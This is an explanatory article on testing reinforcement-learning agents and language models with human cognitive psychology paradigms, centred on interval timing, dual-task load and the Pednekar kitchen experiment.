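# Testing AI Agents with Experiments from Human Cognitive Psychology

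## Why give human experiments to machines

For well over a century, psychologists have designed experiments that isolate one human ability at a time, such as judging how much time has passed. Since the late 2010s, artificial intelligence researchers have been giving some of the same experiments to computer programs to learn how the programs solve problems and how closely they resemble people.

In *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues (2025) trained a program in a simulated kitchen to put an onion in an oven, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. The oven gave no sign that the soup was ready. A second program learned the same job but also had to judge, for part of the cooking time, whether numbers on a counter were below 5. At all four cooking times tested, the second program went for the soup later on average than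 the first. People also tend to respond late when they try to mark off an interval of time while doing something else, and the researchers had built nothing into the program to make it respond late.

A common explanation for why people are late is that timing and the other task compete for shared mental resources. The program might be late because of a similar competition, or for a reason with no human counterpart. The central difficulty of this research is knowing when similar behaviour is evidence of a similar mechanism, meaning the internal parts and operations that produce the behaviour.

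### Terms from psychology and machine learning

A paradigm is a standard experimental design with a fixed task, something the experimenter varies (the manipulation) and something the experimenter measures. In the kitchen, the task is interval production, in which the subject must act after a required duration without using a clock. The manipulation is whether the subject also plays the number game, and the measure is when the subject acts. Psychologists call this a dual-task paradigm. A behavioural signature is a pattern in responses, errors or variability that a paradigm reliably produces in people. In this case, the signature is that people respond later when they are also doing a second task.

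The kitchen program is a reinforcement-learning agent. At each time step, such an agent receives a description of its surroundings, picks one action from a short list and sometimes gets a reward. Over many thousands of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that tended to lead to reward more likely. Nobody specifies how the agent should solve the task, so even the people who built it may not know how it does so.

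The algorithm adjusts a neural network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. In a feedforward network, the output depends only on the present input. An agent with such a network, standing still in front of the oven, receives the same input at the third time step of cooking as at the ninth, so it cannot treat the two moments differently. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each time step to the next, which lets past events influence present actions. The kitchen agents used a common type of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), with 256 units.

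Large language models are networks that learn to predict what comes next in a passage by training on very large amounts of text. Most use a design called the transformer, which takes in the whole passage at once. It has no hidden state in the recurrent sense, although researchers also use "hidden states" to mean the numbers a transformer computes internally for each piece of text. An experimenter can usually test a language model without training it further, by describing the task in words and recording the answer.

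Several of the human patterns come from psychophysics, the study of how judgements depend on the size of a physical stimulus. According to Weber's law, the smallest noticeable difference between two magnitudes grows in proportion to their size. Suppose a listener can just tell a 10-second tone from an 11-second one. The smallest noticeable difference is 1 second, and dividing it by 10 seconds gives a Weber fraction of 0.1. If the law holds, the same listener will need a difference of about 6 seconds to tell a 60-second tone from a longer one.

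The coefficient of variation (CV) measures the scatter of a subject's responses as their standard deviation divided by their mean. Someone who tries many times to press a button after 10 seconds might average 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, for a CV of 0.15. If they then averaged 20 seconds on a 20-second target, a standard deviation of 3 seconds would keep the CV at 0.15, while an unchanged 1.5 seconds would halve it. In human timing, the CV tends to stay constant as the target duration changes, which psychologists call the scalar property.

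A psychometric curve plots the probability of a given answer against the size of the stimulus. In temporal bisection, for instance, a subject learns a short duration and a long one, then classifies durations in between as nearer to one or the other. With 4 and 12 seconds as the learned pair, a subject might answer "long" on 25% of trials at 6 seconds, 50% at 7 seconds and 75% at 8 seconds. Researchers often fit such data with a logistic function,

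P(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − t₀)/k)),

where t is the duration on the trial, t₀ is the point at which both answers are equally likely and k sets how gradual the change is. Here t₀ is 7 seconds and k about 0.9. The distance between the 25% and 75% points, 2 seconds, can serve as the smallest noticeable difference, and dividing it by 7 gives a Weber fraction of about 0.29. A flat curve would mean that duration had no influence on the answers at all.

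### What the method offers

A score is enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether an agent does its job, but it is a poor guide to what the agent has learned. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) made this point about the elaborate game worlds in which researchers were then training agents. Success in such a world draws on several abilities at once and usually permits more than one strategy, so a high score does not show which abilities the agent has. The same is true of people, which is why psychologists moved to tightly controlled tasks.

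Success in the kitchen task can be misleading. When Pednekar and colleagues removed the LSTM, the agent still delivered its soup by standing at the oven and repeating the "interact" action until the soup came out. Checking early carried no penalty, so the agent could earn the reward without timing anything.

Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, describe the general problem as a many-to-one mapping, in which several different cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour. They recommend focusing the comparison on errors, biases and similar patterns instead of success. A well-known puzzle shows why. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? Any sound method gives 5 minutes, so the right answer reveals little about the method used. The answer "100" suggests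 that the respondent continued the pattern of the numbers without working the problem through. Errors can be ambiguous too, because a language model's training data may include the puzzle along with its popular wrong answer.

Researchers already have a large body of human results for many of these tasks. Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) could compare reinforcement-learning agents on *Chronocooked*, a set of timing tasks, with regularities that earlier researchers had drawn from 148 human timing experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 258 experiments from 100 published papers in *CogGym* to compare language models with people. Human data are especially useful for questions that have no answer key, such as who is to blame for an accident.

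There is also a practical argument. A household robot cooking with someone may have to anticipate when that person will think the soup has been on long enough. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that an agent whose timing follows human regularities would predict human timing better. This seems plausible, but their benchmark had no human participants, so it remains a conjecture. The agent also may not need to share human timing errors to predict them, since it could keep accurate time and use a separate model of how people misjudge it.

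Asking language models about themselves is easier than running experiments on them. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires and then behavioural tasks that measured, for example, risk-taking and conformity to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human studies would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, but for most of the models a questionnaire could not replace observing their behaviour.

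### Where the approach came from

Neural networks have served as models of the mind since the 1940s, but most of those models could not be tested in experiments designed for people because they did not look at a screen or respond over time. Psychlab, which the company DeepMind released in 2018, was an early attempt to make such experiments possible for reinforcement-learning agents. It is a simulated laboratory inside a three-dimensional game. A human or artificial subject faces a virtual monitor and responds by directing its gaze.

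Leibo and colleagues used Psychlab to test UNREAL, then one of the leading agents. In visual search, when a target differs from the surrounding items only in its combination of colour and orientation, people take longer to find it as the number of items grows. UNREAL found the target almost every time, as people do, but its reaction time did not change with the number of items. In other experiments, the agent could not make out small shapes that a person could identify at the same image resolution, and it learned faster about large objects than small ones. The researchers therefore enlarged the centre of the agent's view, roughly as the human eye does, and its scores improved on all eight of the laser-tag games they tried. The human comparison was limited, however, because the visual tests used a single observer, who was also an author. Psychlab also counted reaction times in game steps,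 so only the shape of the reaction-time pattern could be compared between people and agents.

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested OpenAI's language model on twelve short written problems from classic studies. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its six mistakes were ones that people commonly make, so all twelve answers could have come from a human participant. After small changes to the problems, its answers no longer resembled people's. One problem asks which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 solved it when the cards appeared in the order A, K, 4, 7, but chose the wrong pair when the order was 4, 7, A, K. The original problems are famous, and they or similar ones were probably in GPT-3's training text.

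Binz and Schulz therefore turned to tasks that a program generates afresh. Across more than 13,000 choices between gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had identified six biases in human decisions by comparing answers to carefully selected pairs of problems. When Binz and Schulz repeated that analysis, GPT-3 showed three of the six. In a game of repeated choices between two uncertain options, GPT-3's choices fell an average of 2.72 points short of the best option, compared with 3.24 for people. Yet it showed no sign of directed exploration, the human habit of trying the less familiar option when there will be time to use what one learns. This difference was visible only because the experiment was designed to separate kinds of exploration. Binz and Schulz compared their task to that of Oskar Pfungst, who showed in the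 early twentieth century that the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic, was reacting to the people watching him.

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gave this kind of work a name and a set of rules. It proposed treating language models as participants in psychology experiments in order to understand their behaviour, not to rank them. An experiment should start from a hypothesis about how the system will behave if it has a certain ability or representation, and how it will behave if it does not. A good control must then rule out other explanations of the expected behaviour. If the behaviour does not appear, the system may still have the ability, since people also make mistakes on sums they can do. Psychologists call this the distinction between performance and competence. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) makes a similar case from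 the study of animal minds, and warns against understating what AI systems can do as well as overstating it.

The experimental procedures have remained useful longer than the findings. UNREAL and GPT-3 are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Hagendorff and colleagues already reported that many human-like biases in earlier language models had largely disappeared from newer ones.

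### Five claims of rising strength

Researchers use "human-like" for results that support very different conclusions. Five claims are worth keeping apart:

1. The agent can do the task.
2. The agent shows an effect in the human direction.
3. The agent follows the human law quantitatively.
4. The agent responds to new manipulations as people do.
5. The agent uses the same mechanism as people.

UNREAL's visual search supports only claim 1, since the agent found the targets without slowing down as humans do. The late soup in the dual-task kitchen supports claim 2, which is only modestly stronger. An effect can only go up, go down or stay flat, so an unrelated cause has a fair chance of moving it in the same direction as in humans.

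A quantitative law is much harder to match by luck. To satisfy claim 3 in a timing task, an agent's responses might have to keep a constant CV, close to the human value, over a wide range of durations. Performing the task well does not help and can hurt, because a program that counted time steps perfectly would have a CV of zero, which no person has. In Chronocooked, Pednekar and colleagues found that recurrent agents with enough memory produced S-shaped psychometric curves much like human ones, but the curves did not match the human regularities quantitatively.

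Claim 4 guards against a match that holds only for the conditions already tested. A system might reproduce a published result because the result was in its training data, or because its designers tuned it until its results matched. Researchers can test for both by changing the experiment in a way that has a known effect on people, while leaving the system unchanged. GPT-3's answers to the twelve classic problems looked human, but they no longer did after Binz and Schulz changed the wording and order.

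The claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. An agent could in principle share a mechanism with people and still fail the task, for instance because it misread the instructions. More human-like behaviour also does not always come with a more human-like mechanism. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent and a feedforward agent to reproduce durations. The recurrent agent was nearly perfect, and its internal activity rose and fell like a counter, much as activity does in part of the monkey brain during a similar task. The feedforward agent had no memory to count with, and instead moved its gaze along a fixed path and in effect read the time from where it was looking. Yet its errors were more human-like than the recurrent agent's. Establishing claim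 5 therefore requires looking inside the agent and knowing what happens inside people, which is still in dispute for timing.

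## Human timing experiments and the patterns they produce

Human timing data come from a handful of simple tasks. Psychologists know the main results well but disagree about what causes them. The details of a task matter because the same disturbance can make people respond too late in one task and too early in another.

### Four timing tasks

In interval production, the experimenter names a duration and the subject tries to produce an interval of that length. Wearden and Wehrman (2022), in *Modelling Feedback Effects on the Production of Short Time Intervals*, ran such a task online with two groups of 22 people. Participants pressed the space bar to start an interval and again when they thought the target time had passed. The screen then showed the elapsed time in milliseconds. The targets were 500, 750, 1,000 and 1,250 milliseconds, with 20 trials each, and the average productions were 551,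 759, 1,007 and 1,236. Targets this short leave little time for counting under one's breath, which experimenters often ask subjects not to do when the targets are longer.

In interval reproduction, the subject experiences a duration instead of being told it, then tries to reproduce it. Plastira and Avraamides (2023), in *The effect of visually filled reproductions on the reproduced durations*, had 70 people listen to clips of scrambled speech lasting 5 to 8 seconds. When a clip ended, the participant waited until the same amount of time seemed to have passed again, then pressed the space bar. The score was the reproduced duration divided by the actual one, so a value below 1 meant the participant had responded too early. In verbal estimation, a closely related task, the subject experiences an interval and then states its length in seconds or minutes, which requires knowing how long a second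 is, while reproduction does not.

The fixed-interval task comes from research on animals. A signal, or the previous reward, starts the interval. A rat may press a lever whenever it likes, but only the first press after, say, 30 seconds brings food. Earlier presses have no effect. A trained rat presses rarely at first and faster as the 30 seconds run out, so the experimenter records when the presses occur. On trials where the experimenter withholds the food, pressing rises to a peak and then falls. The position of the peak shows when the animal expected food, and its width shows how precise that expectation was. The simulated kitchen oven follows the same fixed-interval rule.

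In temporal bisection, people judge a duration instead of timing an action. In *Attentional Mechanisms during the Performance of a Subsecond Timing Task* (Toscano-Zapién, Velázquez-López and Velázquez-Martínez, 2016), participants saw a coloured circle for 200 or 800 milliseconds and pressed one key for "short" and another for "long". They earned a point for each correct answer over 80 training trials. The test then mixed in circles lasting 250, 320, 400, 500 and 640 milliseconds, which earned no points. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each person's "long" answers and used it to calculate the bisection point (the duration at which "long" and "short" are equally likely) and the Weber fraction. Kopec and Brody drew on experiments of this kind to compile the human timing patterns later used to test the Chronocooked agents.

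The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements. Some people kept looking at the centre of the screen, some followed the circle to wherever it appeared, and others did both. The groups did not differ significantly in bisection point or Weber fraction. Even people, then, can produce similar timing results while doing the task in different ways.

### How scatter grows with duration

*The effect of attention and working memory on the estimation of elapsed time* (Polti, Martin and van Wassenhove, 2018) found that the scalar property, a constant coefficient of variation (CV) across durations, held over long intervals. When 48 people estimated intervals of 30, 60 and 90 seconds, the CV did not differ significantly among the three.

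At the short end, the property can fail. In Wearden and Wehrman's experiment, the CV was 0.235 at 500 milliseconds, 0.190 at 750, 0.156 at 1,000 and 0.169 at 1,250. They explain the decline by splitting each production into two parts,

P = D + T,

where T is the time that the subject's timing process contributes and D is everything else, such as preparing and making the key press. T obeys the scalar property, while D stays about the same whatever the target.

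Suppose D and T vary independently, D with a standard deviation of 90 milliseconds and T with a standard deviation of 13% of the target. For a 500-millisecond target, T's standard deviation is 65 milliseconds. Because the variances add, the total standard deviation is √(90² + 65²), or about 111 milliseconds, which gives a CV of 0.22. For a 1,250-millisecond target, the CV falls to 0.15 because the fixed 90 milliseconds are smaller relative to the target. When Wearden and Wehrman reduced the non-timing part in their simulation, its output came close to the scalar property.

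Tests of an artificial agent against the scalar property therefore have to consider the range of durations. An agent with a constant CV would fit the scalar property but might not match people pressing a key after half a second.

### The pull toward the average

People's reproductions also drift toward the average of the durations they have heard or seen. They make the shorter ones too long and the longer ones too short. Karl von Vierordt described this in the nineteenth century, and psychologists call it Vierordt's law, the central tendency effect or regression toward the mean.

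In a task called ready-set-go, two flashes, "ready" and "set", mark out an interval, and the subject presses a key when the same amount of time has passed since "set". Six people did this with three overlapping sets of intervals: 494 to 847 milliseconds, 671 to 1,023, and 847 to 1,200. The 847-millisecond interval was the longest in the first set and the shortest in the last. People tended to reproduce it as shorter in the first set and longer in the last. This pull toward the middle of the set was stronger in the sets with longer intervals.

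A Bayesian model accounts for these results. In Bayesian statistics, one combines new evidence with a prior, which is what one already knew about how likely each possibility was. Here the evidence is a noisy impression of the interval, and the prior is the set of durations that has come up in the experiment. The model has three stages:

1. Noisy measurement. The true interval t_s leaves an impression t_m, drawn from a bell curve centred on t_s with standard deviation w_m × t_s.
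2. Estimate. A fixed rule turns the impression into an estimate, t_e = f(t_m).
3. Noisy production. The subject tries to produce t_e and actually produces t_p, drawn from a bell curve centred on t_e with standard deviation w_p × t_e.

Both sources of noise have the scalar property built in, and the two Weber fractions w_m and w_p are the only numbers that have to be fitted to a person's data. The prior enters through the rule f. When every duration in the set is equally common, the version that fits people best is

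f(t_m) = Σ t · p(t_m | t) / Σ p(t_m | t),

where each sum runs over the durations t in the set and p(t_m | t) is the probability of getting the impression t_m from a true duration t. The result is an average of the possible durations, weighted by how well each explains the impression.

Suppose past intervals form a bell curve around 1.0 second with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the current impression is 1.2 seconds. If the impression also has a standard deviation of 0.1, it gets the same weight as the prior, and the best estimate is 1.1 seconds. If its standard deviation is 0.2, it gets a fifth of the total weight, and the estimate falls to 1.04. Noisier impressions are therefore pulled more strongly toward the average of past intervals. *Conceptually plausible Bayesian inference in interval timing* connects this to the scalar property, under which longer intervals have noisier impressions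 and so should show a stronger pull.

The pull biases responses somewhat, but it can still improve overall accuracy. Mean squared error is the variance of a person's responses plus the square of their bias, and relying on the prior can reduce the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. For the six people in the ready-set-go experiment, the weighted average reproduced both bias and variance well. A rule that ignored the prior produced no pull, and a rule that took the single most probable duration instead of the average produced too little bias and too much variance.

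The model's success does not show that the brain stores a probability distribution and calculates with it. The brain could instead learn through practice which response to give to each impression. *A neural circuit model for human sensorimotor timing* describes a simulated circuit that adjusts its speed to the beats it receives and also reproduces the bias toward the mean. Sadibolova and Terhune (2022), in *The Temporal Context in Bayesian Models of Interval Timing*, point out that the trials just before also affect people's estimates, and that it remains unclear how past intervals shape perceived time. A system that blended each new interval with the last few would show the same bias toward the mean. Because uniform sets of durations do not separate these possibilities well, Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate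 Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, also used skewed and two-peaked sets.

### Clocks, counters and gates

The Bayesian model does not explain how people form their initial impression of duration. The best-known explanation is an internal clock. *How cognitive load affects duration judgments* (Block, Hancock and Zakay, 2010) traces this idea to a model that Michel Treisman proposed in 1963, and describes scalar expectancy theory as that model's most influential successor. Researchers developed that theory to explain timing in animals such as pigeons and rats.

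In scalar expectancy theory, a pacemaker emits pulses at a regular rate. The signal that starts an interval closes a switch, which lets the pulses reach an accumulator that counts them. The signal that ends the interval opens the switch, and the count goes into memory. When the animal later times its own response, a comparator checks the running count against the remembered one and triggers the response when the two are close enough. Models with this structure are called pacemaker-accumulator models.

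A pacemaker alone does not produce the scalar property. If pulses arrived at random, averaging 10 a second, collecting 100 would take 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second. Collecting 400 would take 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, because random early and late pulses partly cancel out. The CV would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. For the CV to stay constant, the noise must multiply the whole count. If the pacemaker ran about 10% fast on some trials and 10% slow on others, the timing error would be about 10% at every duration. Noise in the remembered count could have the same effect.

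Scalar expectancy theory in its original form has no obvious place for distraction. Dan Zakay and Richard Block therefore added a gate between the pacemaker and the accumulator. In their attentional-gate model, the gate opens wider when a person attends to time and narrows when something else takes up attention, so that fewer pulses get through. (Other theorists kept the original design and made the switch itself sensitive to attention.)

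Suppose the pacemaker emits 10 pulses a second and a person has learned that 10 seconds corresponds to 100 pulses. Under load, meaning while the person is also doing a second task, the gate passes 80% of the pulses. The accumulator then gains 8 pulses a second, so a person trying to produce 10 seconds reaches 100 pulses only after 12.5 seconds, which is called overproduction.

In reproduction, the load may come while the person is taking in the interval, so they store only 80 pulses for ten seconds. If they then reproduce the interval without distraction, the accumulator reaches 80 after 8 seconds, and they respond too early. The same loss of pulses therefore causes opposite errors in the two tasks.

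| Task and load | Pulses to reach | Pulses gained per second | Response for a 10-second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either task, no load | 100 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| Production under load | 100 | 8 | 12.5 seconds |
| Reproduction, load while taking in the interval | 80 | 10 | 8 seconds |
| Reproduction, load while responding | 100 | 8 | 12.5 seconds |
| Reproduction, load throughout | 80 | 8 | 10 seconds |

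In general, if the gate passes a fraction a of the pulses while a person perceives an interval of length T, and a fraction b while the person reproduces it, the model predicts a reproduction of T × a/b. If the load is equal in both phases, a equals b and the model predicts no error. A report that a second task "distorts timing" therefore means little unless the reader also knows the timing task and when the load occurred.

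Plastira and Avraamides tested the effect of distracting participants only while they responded. In half of the trials, a cartoon figure stayed on the screen while participants reproduced the clip's duration, with no instruction to pay attention to it. The average ratio of reproduced to actual duration was 0.89 with the figure and 0.85 without. Reproductions were longer with the figure, as the model predicts, and the difference would correspond to a loss of about 4% of the pulses.

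In the same experiment, participants reproduced fast speech as longer than slow speech, with a ratio of 0.94 at four times the normal speed and 0.83 at half speed. If fast speech drew attention away from time, it should have seemed shorter, as videos of fast dancing had in an earlier experiment. The attentional-gate model can explain both results because it also allows arousal to speed up the pacemaker. Unless an experiment measures attention and arousal separately, the model can explain a difference in either direction after the fact.

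### How mental load changes judgements of time

Block and colleagues pooled 117 experiments, the earliest from 1906, to find out how cognitive load affects judgements of intervals of 3 seconds or more. Block and Zakay, two of the three researchers, also originated the attentional-gate model.

The researchers combined tasks with opposite errors by using the ratio of judged to actual duration. In a production task, the requested duration counts as the judged one. Someone who takes 12.5 seconds to produce a 10-second interval therefore has a ratio of 10/12.5, or 0.8, as does someone who reproduces a 10-second interval as 8 seconds. They then expressed the effect of load as the difference between average ratios, divided by the standard deviation.

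When people knew they would have to judge time, heavier load lowered the average ratio by a little under half a standard deviation (-0.46, 95% confidence interval -0.55 to -0.37). When they learned this only afterwards, heavier load raised it by about a quarter of a standard deviation (+0.26, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). The usual explanation for this reversal is that people who have not been attending to time must reconstruct a duration from memory, and an eventful interval leaves more to remember. Consistent with this, the lengthening was large when interruptions or important events divided the interval, and close to zero when there were few or none.

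The kind of load mattered too. These are the results for people who knew they would have to judge time:

| Comparison of heavier with lighter load | Effects | Average effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to stimuli, against only perceiving them | 13 | -0.73 |
| Dividing attention or selecting between sources, against attending to less | 7 | -0.68 |
| Difficult processing, against easy processing | 57 | -0.44 |
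| Trying to memorise material, against no such instruction | 4 | -0.28 (not significant) |
| Unfamiliar material, against familiar | 10 | -0.26 (not significant) |
| Changing the type of processing, against keeping it constant | 3 | +0.01 (not significant) |

The last three rows are only weak evidence that these loads have no effect. The confidence interval for memorising ran from -0.78 to +0.22, so the effect could be larger than the one for difficult processing.

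Production showed the largest effect of any method, at -0.75, compared with -0.58 for reproduction and -0.38 for verbal estimation. However, the production figure comes from only eight effects. A separate group of four effects, from tasks in which people produced a series of intervals, averaged -0.14, which was not significant. Load also made judgements less consistent when people knew they had to judge time, raising the average CV from 0.34 to 0.38. The CV hardly changed when they did not know.

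For their review, Block and colleagues looked for experiments in which people received similar stimuli under heavy and light load. As far as they could, they avoided comparing timing alone with timing plus a second task. A second task often fills an otherwise empty interval with sights, sounds or the subject's own speech, and filled intervals seem longer than empty ones of the same length. This filled-duration illusion could hide the shortening that load produces, or at least distort its size. Their -0.46 is therefore not a direct benchmark for the kitchen agents, which differed in whether they had a second task at all.

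Polti and colleagues made both kinds of comparison. People either attended only to time or watched a stream of letters while the interval ran. In the easiest version of the letter task, called 0-back, they pressed a key when a target letter appeared. In the 1-, 2- and 3-back versions, they had to detect when a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier, so they had to keep updating a short list in memory.

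When people only had to estimate time, they overestimated durations of 30, 60 and 90 seconds by about 7 seconds each. When they also had a letter task, their average estimates were about 29, 55 and 77 seconds. Dividing these by the averages for timing alone gives 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79, close to the 0.8 expected if a gate passed 80% of the pulses. Estimates also became shorter as the memory load increased. The filled-duration illusion cannot easily explain this, since people saw letters in every version.

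The 0-back results fit the gate explanation less well. The task shortened estimates by roughly 5 seconds whether the interval lasted 30, 60 or 90 seconds, but a gate that stayed narrower throughout should shorten them three times as much over 90 seconds as over 30. Polti and colleagues conclude that attention and memory load affect timing in different ways. The evidence for a constant shift is not entirely consistent, because in another analysis the 0-back estimates fell further below the true duration at 90 seconds.

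### Does timing disturb the other task?

If timing and a second task share a limited resource, people should do worse on each when they do both at once. An experimenter can check this by scoring each task when done alone and when done with the other.

Timing and a second task often interfere with each other, but not always. When people generated random numbers while producing a series of 5-second intervals, their intervals became longer and more variable and their numbers became less random. *Processing resources in timing and sequencing tasks* (Brown and Merchant) also reports two-way interference when people produced 5-second intervals while checking statements about the order of two letters, or while monitoring a familiar sequence of events for missing steps. In experiments with 2- and 5-second productions, however, following a moving target, searching a display and doing mental arithmetic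 all disrupted timing, but timing disrupted only the arithmetic. This difference is hard to explain if every task draws equally on a single pool of attention.

Another design isolates smaller steps within the second task. Fortin and Rousseau paired interval production with memory search in 1987, and *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing* (Schweickert, Fortin and colleagues, 2014) used a version of the method. Participants first memorised a short list. On each trial, a tone started as an item appeared. Participants decided whether the item was on the list, but withheld their answer until they judged that the tone had lasted for a target duration learned earlier. They then pressed one of two keys. The choice of key gave their answer, and the time of the press gave the produced interval.

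A longer memorised list gives the participant more to search but adds no sights or sounds during the interval, so the design avoids the filled-duration problem. In the last of the three experiments, participants produced longer intervals when the list was longer. Having to retrieve the list from long-term memory before searching it had no significant effect on the intervals they produced, although the first experiment had shown that retrieval takes extra time.

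Fortin, Schweickert and colleagues (2010) found a similar result for task switching. People answered more slowly when they had to switch between memory search and classifying digits, but the intervals they produced did not change. By contrast, *Timing and Executive Resources* (2013) reported that interval production and a task that emphasised shifting interfered with each other. The results may differ because the 2010 experiment compared trials with and without a switch, while the 2013 study added a whole shifting task, including its other demands.

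### Rival explanations of the human effect

A gate that blocks some pulses could turn a 10-second target into 12.5 seconds, but a distracted person might also count every pulse and notice too late that the target had passed. Doubling the target would help distinguish these explanations. If a gate passes 80% of the pulses, people should produce 25 seconds for a 20-second target. If they notice a fixed 2.5 seconds late, they should produce 22.5 seconds. The explanations also differ on reproduction. If the load ends before the person responds, late noticing should have no effect, but a gate should make the response come too early. Plastira and Avraamides describe an experiment by Zakay and colleagues in which the harder the verbal task during an interval, the shorter people's reproductions of it were. Late noticing may still add to overproduction, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

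Researchers disagree more about what the two tasks compete for. Block and colleagues took their results as support for attentional models but suggested replacing the attentional gate with an "executive" one, controlled by the processes that coordinate mental work. Schweickert and colleagues consider "executive" too broad, since task switching is an executive process and did not lengthen productions in their work. They propose that a process interferes with timing if and only if people's performance on it is related to their complex span, which is the number of items they can recall in order when a brief unrelated activity, such as a subtraction, follows each item. Memory search fits this rule because it interferes with timing and is related to complex span. Task switching also fits, since neither is true of it. The proposal is easier to test than a general appeal to attention, but it rests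 on the few processes for which both relationships are known.

Fortin, Champagne and Poirier (2007) found that a memory task requiring people to search for the order of items lengthened their time productions more than an equally difficult spatial memory task did. Timing may therefore share particular resources with memory for order. If so, a second task's difficulty would poorly predict how much it disturbs timing.

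Some theories have no pacemaker. One proposes that networks of neurons can tell time because their activity keeps changing after a stimulus, so each moment has its own pattern. With no pulse count for a gate to reduce, a second task would have to disturb timing in some other way, perhaps by altering the patterns. This theory was developed for intervals from milliseconds to seconds, and several researchers think the brain handles durations below about a second differently from longer ones. The clock models may therefore be right about only some durations.

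## Timing under a second task: an experiment with reinforcement-learning agents

Pednekar and colleagues reported the kitchen experiment in a short workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. They adapted a whole human experimental paradigm for reinforcement-learning agents, so each part of the human experiment needed a counterpart in the game. The choice of counterparts affects how the agents' late responses can be interpreted.

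### The kitchen and the training

The task is a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, set in a kitchen of five squares by three with an onion dispenser, an oven and a delivery counter. At each time step the agent waits, moves one square in any of four directions, or interacts with whatever is next to it. Putting an onion in the oven starts a hidden timer. As in other fixed-interval tasks, attempts to take the soup out early have no effect, and once the soup is ready it can stay in the oven for any length of time. The target intervals were 7, 8, 9 and 10 time steps. Each delivery earned 1 point, and the agent could deliver as many soups as it had time for in a 100-step episode.

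The dual-task kitchen has one more counter, which displays numbers between 1 and 10 for the first four steps after the onion goes in. The agent earns 1 point immediately for a correct response, which is to interact if the number is below 5 and to wait if it is 5 or more. The number game then stops, and the agent can go to the oven for its soup.

Pednekar and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that lets an agent play for a while and then raises the probability of actions that worked out better than expected. PPO limits how far any one update can change the agent. Training lasted 100,000 time steps, or 1,000 episodes. The researchers also added an entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choice of action unpredictable. The bonus made the agents wander around the grid while the soup cooked, and it was especially helpful in the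 dual-task kitchen. After training, they recorded each agent's behaviour over 25 episodes.

### What the transfer loses

| Element | Human experiment | Kitchen | What the transfer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | An adult who can already judge durations | A network that starts from random connections and learns one version of the job with one target | A timing skill that exists before the second task disturbs it |
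| Instruction | A request to respond after, say, 10 seconds | Points for soup | Any explicit request to keep time |
| Clock | No watch, and time passes continuously | No ready signal, and time advances in equal steps with one action in each | Uncertainty about the pace of time |
| Second task | Something known to take effort | Four steps of numbers at the start of cooking | Knowledge of how demanding the task is |
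| Response | One key press, which ends the interval | The start of a run of oven checks | Commitment to a single moment |
| Motivation | Usually a request to do both tasks well | Points for numbers at once, points for soup on delivery | A stated balance between the tasks |

The most important difference from human dual-task experiments is the participant. A human volunteer has been judging durations for years, and the second task disturbs that skill. The dual-task agent's cooking routine included four steps of the number game from the beginning of training, so it had no earlier timing process for the game to interrupt.

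The numbers also may not have been a burden. An LSTM does the same amount of arithmetic at every time step, whether the agent is comparing numbers or standing still. Comparing a number with 5 only requires looking up which of two actions goes with each of ten symbols. The game may even have helped with timing, because it always ended four steps after the onion went in. An agent with a target of 7 could use the end of the game as a signal, which the single-task agent didn't have, and time only the remaining three steps.

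### Which oven check counts

A person in an interval production experiment responds once. The agent could check the oven as often as it liked, so the researchers had to choose which check to treat as its response. They called it the "first oven check" and used these rules:

- If the agent interacts with the oven at or after the target duration, they record the oven timer at that moment.
- If it interacts too early but then keeps interacting at every step until the soup comes out, they record the timer at the start of that unbroken run.
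- If it interacts too early and does anything else before the soup comes out, they discard the check.

With a target of 10, an agent that interacts at steps 8, 9 and 10 scores 8. One that interacts at 8, steps away at 9 and returns at 12 apparently scores 12, even though it had already tried the oven at 8. The idea is that persistent checking suggests the agent has reached its estimate of the target, while an isolated check may not. In their later work on Chronocooked, Pednekar and colleagues compare the measure to the breakpoint in animal experiments, the moment when an animal switches from waiting to steady responding.

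The rule is reasonable for agents that an entropy bonus has made erratic, but it is more likely to discard earlier checks. Suppose an agent at the oven checks again with probability 0.9 at each step. A run of checks that starts one step before the target has a 90% chance of counting, while the chance for a run that starts four steps before is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The recorded average is therefore later than the agent's true average, and the bias is larger for an agent that is more likely to leave the oven. Pednekar and colleagues do not report how many checks they discarded for each agent, so this bias could account for some of the difference between the two kitchens.

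### What the agents did

The dual-task agent's first oven check was, on average, statistically significantly later than the single-task agent's at all four targets (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers call this overproduction relative to the single task. This describes only the difference between the agents, so the same result would appear if the single-task agent checked too early and the dual-task agent checked exactly on time.

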